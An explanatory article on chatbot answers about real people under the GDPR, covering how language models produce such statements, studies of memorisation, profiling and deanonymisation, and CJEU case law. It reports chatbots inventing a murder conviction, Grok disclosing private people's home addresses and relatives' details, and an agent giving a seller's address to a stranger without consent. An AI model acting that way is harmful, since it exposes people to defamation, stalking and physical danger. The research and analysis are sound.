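# Personal information in chatbot answers: when what a language model says about someone becomes a data protection issue

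## How a chatbot comes to make statements about a person

Chatbots such as ChatGPT generate their answers with a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text. Much of that text is about real people, and users also ask about real people. An answer that contains information about an identifiable person can fall under data protection law, which governs how organisations handle information about individuals. The best-known such law is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, in Norway, asked ChatGPT what information it had about him, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer also included his correct home town and the correct number and sex of his children, as the privacy organisation noyb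 reported in *AI hallucinations* (2025) when it filed a complaint over the case.

### From prompt to answer

A language model consists of parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, rather than a table of facts to look up. The IWGDPT's *Working Paper on Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), written by data protection commissioners and independent experts from many countries, describes how a training program sets these parameters by repeating four steps. The program takes a passage from the training text, gives the model everything except the last word, compares the model's prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Developers typically take the text for this pre-training from scraped websites and digitised books. They then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of example conversations and on human rankings of its answers, so that it responds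 to requests rather than merely continuing text.

When a user types a question (the prompt), the system splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From these the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. A sentence about someone's past is therefore produced one token at a time, and each token affects what follows. Once the text contains "a court convicted her of", the name of some offence is by far the most likely continuation.

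A chatbot usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). If three candidate birth years have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the system picks the top-scoring year about 67% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 87% at 0.5, and only about 51% at 2. Two users who ask the same question may therefore read different years, and a single test of a chatbot does not establish what it will answer later. A system that always takes the top-scoring token avoids most of this variation, but the top-scoring year can still be wrong.

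Commercial chatbots add more steps around this loop. The provider, the company that develops and offers the model, can put system instructions before the user's question, for example to decline requests for home addresses. Users generally do not see these instructions. A business that builds its own product on the model can add further instructions.

Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they search the web or open stored documents and add the text they find to the model's input, next to the question. OpenAI described ChatGPT's retrieval to four Canadian privacy authorities, whose findings appear in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). A search starts automatically when the model determines that a question may need newer or additional information, and users can also turn search on themselves. Chatbots can also filter prompts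 and answers. After some correction requests, OpenAI adds the person's name or other verified details to a blocklist that its filters apply to both.

### Four origins of a statement

A chatbot's statement about a person can come from the model's training, text in its input, or a guess based on clues, or it can have no particular source.

A language model can recall information about a person from its training without using a database. If many training pages gave the same date of birth after a name, repeated adjustments during training make that date the most likely continuation, and the model can reproduce it without a page in its input. Researchers call this memorisation. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, point out that models output training data both word for word and in generalised form. They write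 that whether this happens to a given person's information depends on how well known the person is, although information on an ordinary website may be enough.

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, measured how uneven this recall is. They asked 36 models an open question about each of 4,685 people, products and other named things, without retrieval. Every model recognised the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. On average, about 40% of the models recognised a given working researcher, and about 12% recognised a given gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad. People became known to the models through a named piece of work, such as a method or a prize-winning paper; a medal alone did little. Nearly everyone in the sample had some professional distinction, so the rate for a private person is presumably lower still.

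A model can also repeat or summarise text that it has not memorised, if that text is retrieved or pasted into its input. It can describe someone from a staff page found through a web search, or from a CV that an employer uploads, even if the person's name appears nowhere in its training data. ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks who a person is, and according to noyb it has stopped presenting Holmen as a murderer.

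A model can also produce a fact that no text states, which is called attribute inference. It may infer someone's home district from posts that mention a tram line and a school, or their sex from a first name, and the guess may be a good one. Li and Shi had to account for this in their test. Their question described each person's role, employer and field, and a model can write several true sentences from such a description even if its parameters contain no trace of the name. They therefore gave no credit for anything a model could derive from the question.

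The remaining statements are inventions, usually called hallucinations. The BBC article *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* explains these as AI systems inventing information and presenting it as fact. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes one way this happens in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is active by default leads the model to answer that it has too little information. For a famous name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a component that responds to known names suppresses this circuit, and the model answers. For the unknown "Michael Batkin", the circuit stayed active and the model declined. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" component, the model stated quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

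The same error occurs without tampering when a name is familiar from training but the model has no other information about the person. The familiarity suppresses the refusal, and the model generates something plausible. If other models work similarly, they are most likely to invent facts about people who appear only occasionally on the web, rather than about celebrities or complete unknowns. It is far from certain that they do, because Anthropic studied one model, and its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts.

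A claim that a chatbot has memorised may still be false, for example because it comes from a mistaken forum post, and one it has invented may be correct by chance. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) labels any specific guess a hallucination, even a correct one, whereas in common usage the word implies that the statement is false.

### Why the reader usually cannot tell

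A chatbot produces recalled, retrieved, inferred and invented statements through the same process and in the same fluent prose, often within one sentence. ChatGPT's answer about Holmen mixed true and false details, and the technology news site The Decoder, in *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*, says it is unclear how ChatGPT produced the answer. It might well have guessed the number and sex of his children. It is less likely to have guessed his home town, which suggests that it drew on some source, but noyb's account does not identify one.

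Even investigators with more time than an ordinary user have had difficulty checking ChatGPT's answers. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial partners tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, earlier models behind ChatGPT. In one answer, ChatGPT wrongly described an academic as having taken part in a research project, and it confidently repeated the claim when the testers asked for confirmation. The authorities concluded that checking an answer that cites no sources is neither practical nor feasible, because the information could come from any of a huge number of web pages or from none.

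Asking the model where it got a statement is little help, because it generates that answer the same way it generated the statement. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but they could see two parallel computations inside the model, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. Li and Shi also found that when models reported on their own knowledge, the reports reflected general patterns in the training text rather than what the particular model could recall.

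Links best help a reader trace a chatbot's statement to its source, because the reader can compare the statement with the linked page. But a chatbot does not run a search for every question, and a link beside a paragraph does not prove that every clause came from that page. When a model recalls a statement from its training, even the provider has difficulty tracing the source. OpenAI told the Canadian authorities that its models contain no record of which training data changed which parameters.

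### The legal vocabulary

The GDPR defines most of the relevant terms in Article 4. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person; Canadian statutes use the term "personal information". The person the information relates to is the data subject. Holmen was both the data subject and the user. When a patient looks up a dentist, the dentist is the data subject and may never learn of the answer.

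Processing covers almost anything done with personal data, including collecting, storing, disclosing and deleting them. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Generative AI and data protection*, divides a model's life into collecting the training data, training the model and using the trained model, and argues that the GDPR may apply at every stage that involves personal data. The GDPR also binds companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, which is why it matters for American chatbots.

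The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, and it carries the main duties. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions, as a payroll firm does for an employer.

Article 5 sets out the principles that every controller must follow:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: it needs a legal ground, must treat people fairly and must be open about what it does.
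- Purpose limitation: it collects data for stated purposes and does not reuse them in ways that conflict with those purposes.
- Data minimisation: it processes only the data that the purpose requires.
- Accuracy: it keeps data correct and, where necessary, up to date, and takes reasonable steps to erase or correct wrong data without delay.
- Storage limitation: it keeps data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires.
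- Integrity and confidentiality: it protects data against unauthorised access, loss and damage.
- Accountability: it must be able to demonstrate that it follows the other principles.

Data subjects, for their part, have rights against the controller, all of them subject to conditions or exceptions:

- Information (Articles 13 and 14): to learn who is processing their data, and for what.
- Access (Article 15): to obtain a copy of the data and details such as the available information on their source.
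- Rectification (Article 16): to have wrong data corrected and incomplete data completed.
- Erasure (Article 17): to have data deleted, for instance when the controller processed them unlawfully.
- Restriction (Article 18): to have most use of the data stop, for instance during a dispute over their accuracy.
- Portability (Article 20): to receive, in a machine-readable format, data that they themselves provided.
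- Objection (Article 21): to oppose certain processing on grounds relating to their own situation.
- Automated decisions (Article 22): to be free from decisions that a machine takes alone and that affect them seriously.

A data protection authority, the public body that enforces these rules, can demand information and access to a company's data and premises. Under Article 58 it can warn or reprimand a controller, order it to grant a data subject's request, order it to correct or erase data, and restrict or ban the processing. It can also impose fines, which for breaches of the principles or of data subjects' rights can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In Holmen's case, noyb asked the Norwegian authority for a fine and for orders to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model.

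### Six answers about Marta Lind

Six answers about one fictional person cover the main situations. Marta Lind is a dentist at the Strandgatan Dental Clinic in Gothenburg, Sweden. She was born on 14 March 1981, has no criminal record, and is known to few people other than her patients and acquaintances. In each case, the user is a private individual other than Lind, using a general-purpose chatbot that its provider offers directly to the public in the EU.

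1. The workplace answer. The user asks where Marta Lind practises. The system searches the web, opens the clinic's staff page and generates, with a link: "Marta Lind is a dentist at the Strandgatan Dental Clinic in Gothenburg." This is true.

2. The birth-date answer. The user asks when she was born, and no search runs. The date stood on several old results pages of a sailing club when the provider collected its training text, and the model reproduces it: "Marta Lind's date of birth is 14 March 1981." This is true as well.

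3. The conviction answer. The user asks for a short profile of the Gothenburg dentist Marta Lind, again without a search. The profile includes the sentence "In 2019 a court convicted Marta Lind of insurance fraud for billing treatments she had never carried out." There was no such case, and no training text mentions one.

4. The illness answer. The user pastes in a dozen of Lind's social media posts, which mention tiredness, numb fingers and regular hospital appointments but name no disease, and asks what is wrong with her. The model generates: "Marta Lind probably has multiple sclerosis." Neither the user nor the provider knows whether that is right.

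5. The story answer. The user asks for a short crime story about Marta Lind, a dentist in Gothenburg. The story contains the same sentence as the conviction answer, word for word: "In 2019 a court convicted Marta Lind of insurance fraud for billing treatments she had never carried out." The user knows that it is fiction.

6. The refusal. The user asks for her home address, and the reply reads: "I can't share private information about Marta Lind." Fine-tuning, a system instruction or an output filter could each have produced it, and the user has no means of finding out which.

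## What tests show about the personal information models give out

The six answers about Marta Lind are fictional, and some would be much easier to get from a real chatbot than others. Researchers have tested how well models recall facts about named people, how well they guess personal attributes from clues, and what they can put together about a private person by searching the web. Most of this work dates from 2025 and 2026, but many of the models tested are older, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may do better.

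### Correct answers that prove little

A correct answer in a test of recall may be a guess. A model that answers "Swedish" when someone asks for the native language of Marta Lind, who lives in Gothenburg, may have memorised a page about her, or it may have guessed from her name or from the fact that most people in Gothenburg speak Swedish. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, add that a model can also combine several indirect clues from its training data, and the output alone does not show which of these happened.

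Suppose a tester asks a model for the native languages of 100 people in Sweden, 80 of whom grew up speaking Swedish, and 84 of the answers are correct. A program that always answered "Swedish" would have scored 80. If the model recalls the language of a share k of the people and guesses the rest with success rate g, its score is s = k + (1 − k)g, which gives k = (s − g)/(1 − g). If it always guesses "Swedish", g is 0.80 and k is 0.20, so it recalls 20 people's languages and guesses 64 of the other 80 correctly. But if it also uses names, for instance by answering "Finnish" for someone with the surname Virtanen, its guesses may be right 84% of the time, and it could then score 84 without recalling anyone's language (k = 0).

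This problem almost disappears for a full date of birth. Staufer and colleagues put the chance of guessing one at less than 1 in 35,000, so g is close to zero, and a correct date very probably comes from the training data. The birth-date answer about Lind would therefore be good evidence of memorisation, while a correct statement of her sex or native language would be almost no evidence of it.

A model can guess a fact that has only a few possible answers, so tests of such facts need a control. Li and Shi ran their recognition test on invented researchers, founders and medallists, and at most about 2% of the models' answers about these people counted as recognition. Guessing therefore cannot account for much of the 40% they found for working researchers.

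Testers can also compare likelihoods. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, did this for 200 people and 15 open models, whose internal probabilities anyone can read. For each fact, the test compares the true value with false values of the same kind, in several wordings. Slightly simplified, the score of a value v for a person with the name h is

A(h, v) = ln[p(v|h) / p(v|h₀)] − α × average of ln[p(v|h̃) / p(v|h₀)]

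Here p(v|h) is the probability of the value after the person's name, h₀ is a neutral subject such as "this person", the average runs over similar names h̃, and α is a weight. The first term measures how much the name raises the probability of the value. The second subtracts the average effect of similar names.

If a model gives "Swedish" a probability of 0.90 after Lind's name, 0.03 after "this person" and 0.87 after similar names, the score with α = 1 is ln 30 − ln 29, or about 0.03, so almost nothing in the answer is specific to her. If it gives the birth year 1981 a probability of 0.30 after her name and 0.015 after both "this person" and similar names, the score is ln 20, or about 3. Staufer counts a fact as memorised if the true value ranks first in most of the wordings. By this measure, models memorised more about people with a larger web presence, and larger models memorised more than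 smaller ones.

### Famous and ordinary people

Commercial chatbots do not let outsiders see the probability of a sentence of their choice, so Staufer and Morehouse (2026) adapted the method in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*. They gave a model an unfinished statement, such as a name followed by "lives in" and the first two letters of a possible answer, and told it to complete the last word. They repeated this in up to five wordings, with the first letters of the true answer and of 20 random alternatives, and recorded which answer the model gave most consistently. The test covered 50 attributes, eight models, 100 famous people and 100 invented names.

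For famous people, the models did well on stable facts that many websites repeat. At least 83% of the birth dates that GPT-4o and GPT-5 settled on were correct. The commercial models also reproduced religion, party membership and sexual orientation, often with more than 80% of their answers correct. They were mostly wrong about net worth and step-parents. Overall performance was measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of true values it found. Grok-3 scored 0.54 and GPT-5 scored 0.47, while two small open models scored 0.16 and 0.19. These scores are somewhat too low because the automatic marking rejected answers such as "doctorate" when the reference answer was "Doctor of Philosophy".

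Models gave less consistent answers about the invented people, as they should, but several repeated the same stock answers with high confidence. These included "ambidextrous" for handedness, "+1" for a phone number and "bisexual" for sexual orientation. A model can therefore attach a sensitive attribute to a name without having any information about the person. Only Ministral 8B Instruct showed almost no confidence in any answer about an invented name.

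Staufer and Morehouse then recruited 303 residents of 19 EU countries. Each entered a full name, chose three of the 50 attributes and typed in the true answers. By the participants' own judgement, GPT-4o's top guess was correct in 45% of cases, with large differences between attributes:

| Attribute | Participants who chose it | Top guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% |
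| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Height | 47 | 0% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% |

Most of the attributes near the top could be guessed correctly. First names usually reveal sex. A program that always answered "heterosexual" would probably have done about as well as the model on sexual orientation, and the model presumably did well on the number of people killed because the answer was zero. Accuracy was 50% among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% among the others. Whether the name was common or rare made little difference.

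Some of the results suggest recall. Participants reported 61% accuracy for facts they had seen or put online, compared with 32% for other facts. But people are probably more likely to have put their sex or languages online than their weight, so part of the gap may arise because those attributes are easier to guess.

Staufer and Morehouse also point out that GPT-4o did fairly well on less common traits such as blue eyes, where a model that always guessed the most common colour would fail. The test's design weakens this argument because the random two-letter alternatives always included a vowel, so "bl" for blue or "br" for brown could come only from the participant's own entry. Such hints made up a small part of the prompts for each attribute, and it is unclear how much they raised the scores. The hints also affect the two birth dates counted as correct, since the prompts contained the first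 two digits and the tool often cut dates short.

For ordinary people, then, the study is much better evidence that GPT-4o can guess facts from a name than that it has memorised facts about them. It provides the least evidence about the most sensitive facts. In a separate survey of 155 people, Staufer and Morehouse found that people worried most about phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions, but fewer than 3% of the later participants tested their phone number or medical condition. This may be why participants considered only 4% of the outputs a privacy violation. Even so, 72% wanted models to erase or correct personal data generated about them.

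### How often a fact appeared in training

Repetition in the training text strongly increases recall. Earlier experiments by Nicholas Carlini and others, which Nolte and colleagues summarise, found that word-for-word memorisation grows with the number of times a passage occurs in training, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. A longer prompt gives the model more text to continue from. Estimates of the share of training text that models memorise verbatim range from 0.1% to 10%. In some settings, researchers extracted large amounts of training text by deliberately attacking models, but an ordinary question about a person is a much weaker test of what a model has memorised.

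Providers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicate passages before training, according to Staufer's review of earlier work. They cannot easily eliminate it. Germany's federal data protection authority, BfDI (2025), treats it as established that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim. The legal argument over whether a model itself contains personal data depends partly on such findings.

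Li and Shi tested whether models recognised 258 news events from 2021 to 2023 and compared the results with daily visits to the events' Wikipedia pages. How high attention peaked explained about 34% of the variation in recognition, and how long it lasted added only about 4 percentage points. Their explanation is that most of the texts that mention an event appear around its peak. The experiment did not test this directly for people, but if the same holds for them, models may still recognise a private person who was briefly at the centre of a scandal long after the public has lost interest.

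Recognition also depends on where people work. On average, about 64% of the models recognised a given computer scientist at an American university, compared with 33% for one in China and 26% for one in India. Li and Shi still found differences between universities when they compared researchers with similar numbers of citations. They attribute these differences to the amount of English text on the web.

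Being named on a list adds very little to a person's score. The engineers OpenAI listed as contributors to its GPT-5 report scored 9%, although the report concerns one of the best-known AI systems in the world. Li and Shi also tested every medallist from a 2009 Chinese informatics contest, many of whom have presumably had no public career since. Gold medallists scored 10%, silver medallists 3% and bronze medallists 2%. The silver and bronze scores were barely distinguishable from those of invented people.

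The sailing club's results pages, which give Marta Lind's date of birth, are much the same kind of list. A real model could therefore give the correct date, but it would more probably decline or invent one. A correct answer would be more likely if many sites had copied the pages.

### Guessing from text and photos

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case of attribute inference, in which a commuter complains in a post about waiting to make a hook turn, is annoyed at the new price of a 34D and remembers watching the television series *Twin Peaks* after school. A model can conclude that the writer is a woman of about 45 to 50 in Melbourne. Hook turns, in which drivers turn right from the left lane, are typical of Melbourne, 34D is a bra size, and the series first ran in 1990.

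Robin Staab and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on this ability, giving models posts from the discussion site Reddit. According to Staufer, large models predicted traits such as location, gender and income with up to 85% accuracy. Some correct answers could be lucky guesses here too, especially for gender, where a coin toss is right half the time. An exact location is much harder to guess by chance.

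It is less clear whether models guess better than people do. Like Staab and colleagues, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that models do not necessarily outperform people, because a skilled investigator would notice the same clues. Models are cheaper, though. Few people would pay an investigator to read years of a stranger's posts, but a model can do it in minutes.

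There is little evidence on how well models infer health conditions. All nine of GPT-4o's guesses about medical conditions in Staufer and Morehouse's study were wrong, but the model had little information beyond a name. In the Marta Lind example, the user instead supplies a dozen posts that mention symptoms. The 85% figure does not apply to that task either, because two or three local details can identify a town almost with certainty, while tiredness and numb fingers fit many diseases.

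The most specific evidence about photographs comes from a single incident. Dave Portnoy, the founder of the media company Barstool Sports, posted a picture of the front lawn of his Florida home on the social network X. Wilkins reported in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address* that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, then appeared to reveal the exact address. Engadget's *Grok would prefer a second Holocaust over harming Elon Musk* adds that the reply mentioned the manatee-shaped mailbox, and that a Google Street View image of the address seems to match the photo. But Portnoy is a celebrity, and Grok may have taken the address from a web page and mentioned the mailbox only as an added detail.

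It takes no guesswork to tell where some photographs were taken, because the hidden data that cameras store in picture files can include the location. Chen and colleagues collected 49 images while building profiles of researchers, and seven still contained this data.

### Building a profile with web search

Web search makes far more difference than recall when the subject is not famous. Chen and colleagues asked several models about 30 people who had agreed to take part and had each been first author on a paper at a recent computer science conference. They gave the models only each person's name and main affiliation, then checked every fact by hand.

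Without search, four of the five models made no correct claims, and about 7% of the claims made by the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were correct. Three models declined most requests, so they may be able to recall more than the test showed. DeepSeek V3 never declined and made about three claims per person, all of them wrong.

With search, the results depended heavily on the product. About 71% of GPT-4o's facts were then correct, and 53% of those from the AI search engine Perplexity, but three other models stayed below 10%. Chen and colleagues also built an agent, a program in which a model plans and carries out many searches on its own. They compared it with human experts:

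| Set-up | Facts per person | Correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 3.7 | 0% | 4 seconds |
| GPT-4o with search | 7.6 | 71% | 13 seconds |
| GPT-4o with search and longer reasoning | 9.2 | 92% | 4.6 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

A profile from the agent cost less than $3. The human experts made no mistakes, but they found about a sixth as many facts as the agent with Gemini. An ordinary user would get results closer to those in the second or third row, which are enough for a short and mostly correct profile.

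Academics leave unusually many traces on the web, and Chen and colleagues describe their sample as a worst case. They therefore repeated the test with 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations. The agent, now running on GPT-4.1, found an average of 68 facts per person in about six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed that 92% were correct. Three quarters of the volunteers discovered information that someone had published without their consent. However, about half of the study's participants were scholars, so the figures are probably still too high for the general population.

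Separate facts about a person can add up to something more sensitive. One volunteer had a public account about hobbies, with posts from cafés near work, weekend posts from another city and reviews of expensive restaurants. The agent used these to work out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. No single post contained any of this, and the volunteer confirmed that it was accurate. In a survey of 60 people, Chen and colleagues found that respondents considered such conclusions more invasive than facts a stranger could look up, but disagreed widely on whether investigating someone's public information violates privacy at all.

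Refusals depended on the product as much as on the model. Google's research mode for Gemini 2.5 Pro declined all 30 requests, but the same model declined only 3% of them when it ran in the researchers' agent. So even if one service refuses a request, like the one for Marta Lind's address, another service built on the same model might answer it.

### Putting a name to an anonymous account

A model can also try to identify the owner of an anonymous account. An earlier study found that postcode, birth date and sex are enough to single out 87% of Americans. Identifying people from such details used to require either structured data or a lot of manual work. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models can now do that work.

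In one study, researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. They gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what each user had written. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases, so about 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, the agent identified 25% to 52% of users, and 72% to 90% of the names it gave were correct.

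These users had never tried to hide their identities, and Lermen and colleagues say these profiles are much easier to identify than most anonymous accounts. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent apparently identified nine. It named the wrong person for two, and declined or gave no name for the other 22. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants, so the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

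Lermen and colleagues also tried matching accounts within large, fixed sets of candidates, at a setting where 99% of the matches were correct. Their method linked 45% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older technique that didn't use language models. It matched only 2.8% of Reddit users across different film communities. People who discuss only films are therefore still hard to find, at least by this method, unlike people who mention an employer, a former university and a side project. In both experiments every account had a true match among the candidates, which makes the task easier than a search on the open web.

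### Home addresses and phone numbers

Home addresses are the clearest case of information that can lead to physical harm, and they have sometimes been easy to get from a chatbot. Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, reports that the technology site Futurism gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. The prompts were as simple as a name followed by the word "address". Ten answers contained the person's correct current home address, seven an outdated one, and another four a correct work address. Grok declined outright only once. Without being asked, it often added phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests.

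A test on 33 people is enough to establish that Grok disclosed real street addresses, because guessing one by luck is practically impossible, but it is too small to estimate reliably how often this happens. Shared names were a greater problem. In about a dozen cases Grok gave details of other people, sometimes listing namesakes with their supposed addresses, so a user looking for one person could go to a stranger's home.

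Grok probably looked up the addresses rather than having memorised them. Dupré suggests that it searched the databases of data brokers, companies that collect, publish and trade in personal details, and combined the results with social media and workplace pages. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the American privacy organisation EPIC, dates the test to December 2025 and also links the disclosures to data brokers. Their databases are often hard to use, and a chatbot makes them much easier to search. The people in the test were Americans, and results may differ in countries where fewer home addresses are online.

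An AI agent can also disclose an address that nobody was searching for. In October 2026, Sataua reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Meta's agent Muse had given a buyer the home address of a seller on Facebook Marketplace and arranged for the buyer to pick up the goods, both without the seller's knowledge.

AI systems have reportedly given private phone numbers to people who were looking for a business or service. Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, a Slovenian reprint of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that a Reddit user received calls for about a month from people looking for a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith. Google's AI had reportedly sent them to the wrong number. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that people contacted an engineer in Spain at least eight times in three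 months because Gemini and ChatGPT had given out his private number as that of pharmacies and other businesses. The answers could expose him without naming him. The cause of the error is still unclear.

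## When an answer counts as personal data

The GDPR applies to a chatbot's answer only if the answer contains personal data. Article 4(1) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if others can single them out directly or indirectly, for example through a name, an identification number, location data or features of their physical, genetic, economic or social identity. If an answer contains no personal data, the person it describes has no right under the GDPR to see, correct or erase it, and data protection authorities have no power over it.

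The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, has clarified the parts of the definition in four cases, about an exam, a website's visitor logs, a failed bank and a press release. None of them involved a language model. The first two arose under the directive that preceded the GDPR and the other two under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets the definitions in all three laws in the same way.

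### Any information

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same exam four times. In 2010 he asked the accountants' institute for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, and the Irish Data Protection Commissioner said that exam scripts are generally not personal data. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU ruled that both Nowak's answers and any comments by the examiner were his personal data. The court read "any information" in the legal definition of personal data to include opinions and assessments as well as objective facts, whether or not the information is sensitive or private.

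A chatbot's answer can therefore be personal data even if it is trivial or publicly known. Marta Lind's workplace counts even though the clinic publishes it. A birthday greeting that a friend asks a chatbot to write for her also counts, because it contains her name and reveals her birthday.

Some scholars think the definition of personal data has become too broad to be useful. Purtova (2018), in *The law of everything*, warned that all information might soon be personal data or contain it, because technology keeps making people easier to identify and almost any information can affect someone. Chatbots add to this concern because they can generate a new sentence about anyone with almost no effort.

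### Relating to a person

According to *Nowak*, information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Nowak's exam script was linked to him in all three ways. Its content showed what he knew, the institute had collected it to assess him, and the result could affect whether he entered the profession.

Information needs only one link to a person, through its content, purpose or effect, as the CJEU made clear in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, invited comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The EU's lower court, the General Court, ruled that the supervisor should have examined the content, purpose and effect of the views in the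 comments. The CJEU disagreed, because an opinion is necessarily linked to the person who holds it.

An answer about a named person nearly always relates to that person through its content. An answer that appears to be about something else can still relate to a person through its effect. The answers that listed an engineer's private phone number as a business's number were not about him, but they led strangers to call him. Since a phone number can also identify its owner, the number was probably his personal data in those answers too.

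Under this test, the exam questions were not Nowak's personal data. The Court contrasted an exam, which measures one candidate, with a representative survey, which seeks information independent of any individual. By the same reasoning, an answer about how common back pain is among dentists does not relate to Lind, even though she is a dentist. It does relate to her if the user asks about her back and the model applies the figure to her.

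Information can also relate to several people. The examiner's comments were the examiner's personal data as well as Nowak's, and an answer stating that Lind's brother is in prison would be personal data about both siblings.

### A natural person

A natural person is a human being, not a company. The annual turnover of a large dental clinic is therefore not personal data, but the turnover of a practice with a single owner may be, because it can reveal what that owner earns.

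The GDPR does not cover data about dead people, although member states may make their own rules for it. An answer about a dead person can still relate to a living one. Each child of a parent with Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it, so if a chatbot writes that Lind's late father had the disease, it also discloses something about Lind's health. If it falsely writes that Lind herself died in 2021, the GDPR still applies because she is alive.

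### Identified or identifiable

A full name with an occupation and a city usually identifies someone directly. Indirect identification is harder to judge, because it depends on what else people know or can find out.

In *Breyer* (2016), the CJEU considered the German government's logs of visitors to its websites, which contained dynamic IP addresses, the changing numbers that internet providers assign to customers' connections. The government could not identify a visitor from the address alone, but the visitor's internet provider could. According to SCL's *Breyer*, an article from a British association for technology law, the Court reasoned that the visitor was identifiable because the government would have legal channels for obtaining the missing information after a cyberattack. The result would be different if the law prohibited identification, or if identification took so much time, money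 and labour that the risk of it was insignificant.

In the Banco Popular judgment, the court added that the same information can be personal data for one organisation but not for another. The Single Resolution Board could match the codes to names, so the comments remained personal data for the Board. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor work out the names by cross-checking other sources. As the title of *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* indicates, Chiara (2025) reads the judgment as making the definition depend on who holds the information.

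Under the same judgment, if a controller makes impersonal information available to someone who can reasonably identify the person it describes, the information is personal data for the recipient and, indirectly, for the controller. In many cases, a chatbot provider therefore cannot rule out that an answer is personal data just because nobody at the company can tell whom it describes, since the user may be able to find out.

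The CJEU applied the test to a description without a name in *OC v Commission* (2024). In 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, issued a press release about an alleged fraud by a "promising young scientist". It gave her nationality, her gender, the size of her grant (about €1.1 million) and the fact that her father worked at the same Greek university. A German journalist worked out who she was. The General Court had held that an average reader without additional knowledge could not have done so, and that the release therefore contained no personal data about her. The CJEU overturned this judgment. It later summarised its approach as asking whether the public concerned could reasonably identify her, in particular by combining the release with information on the internet.

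A chatbot's answer can identify someone in the same way. "The only dentist at the Strandgatan clinic who sails competitively" would identify Lind to her colleagues and to anyone who found the staff page and the sailing club's results.

Language models also make such searches easier. The GDPR's preamble lists the cost of identification, the time it takes and the technology available as relevant factors, so a description that was anonymous in practice when the Court decided *Breyer* may identify someone today. Lermen and colleagues' experiments with anonymous accounts suggest as much. But they could rarely match the accounts of people who discussed only films, so many descriptions presumably still identify nobody.

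### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) calls the proposal an "entity-relative" test. Information would not be personal data for a company that could not itself identify the person, even if someone else could, including a later recipient of the information.

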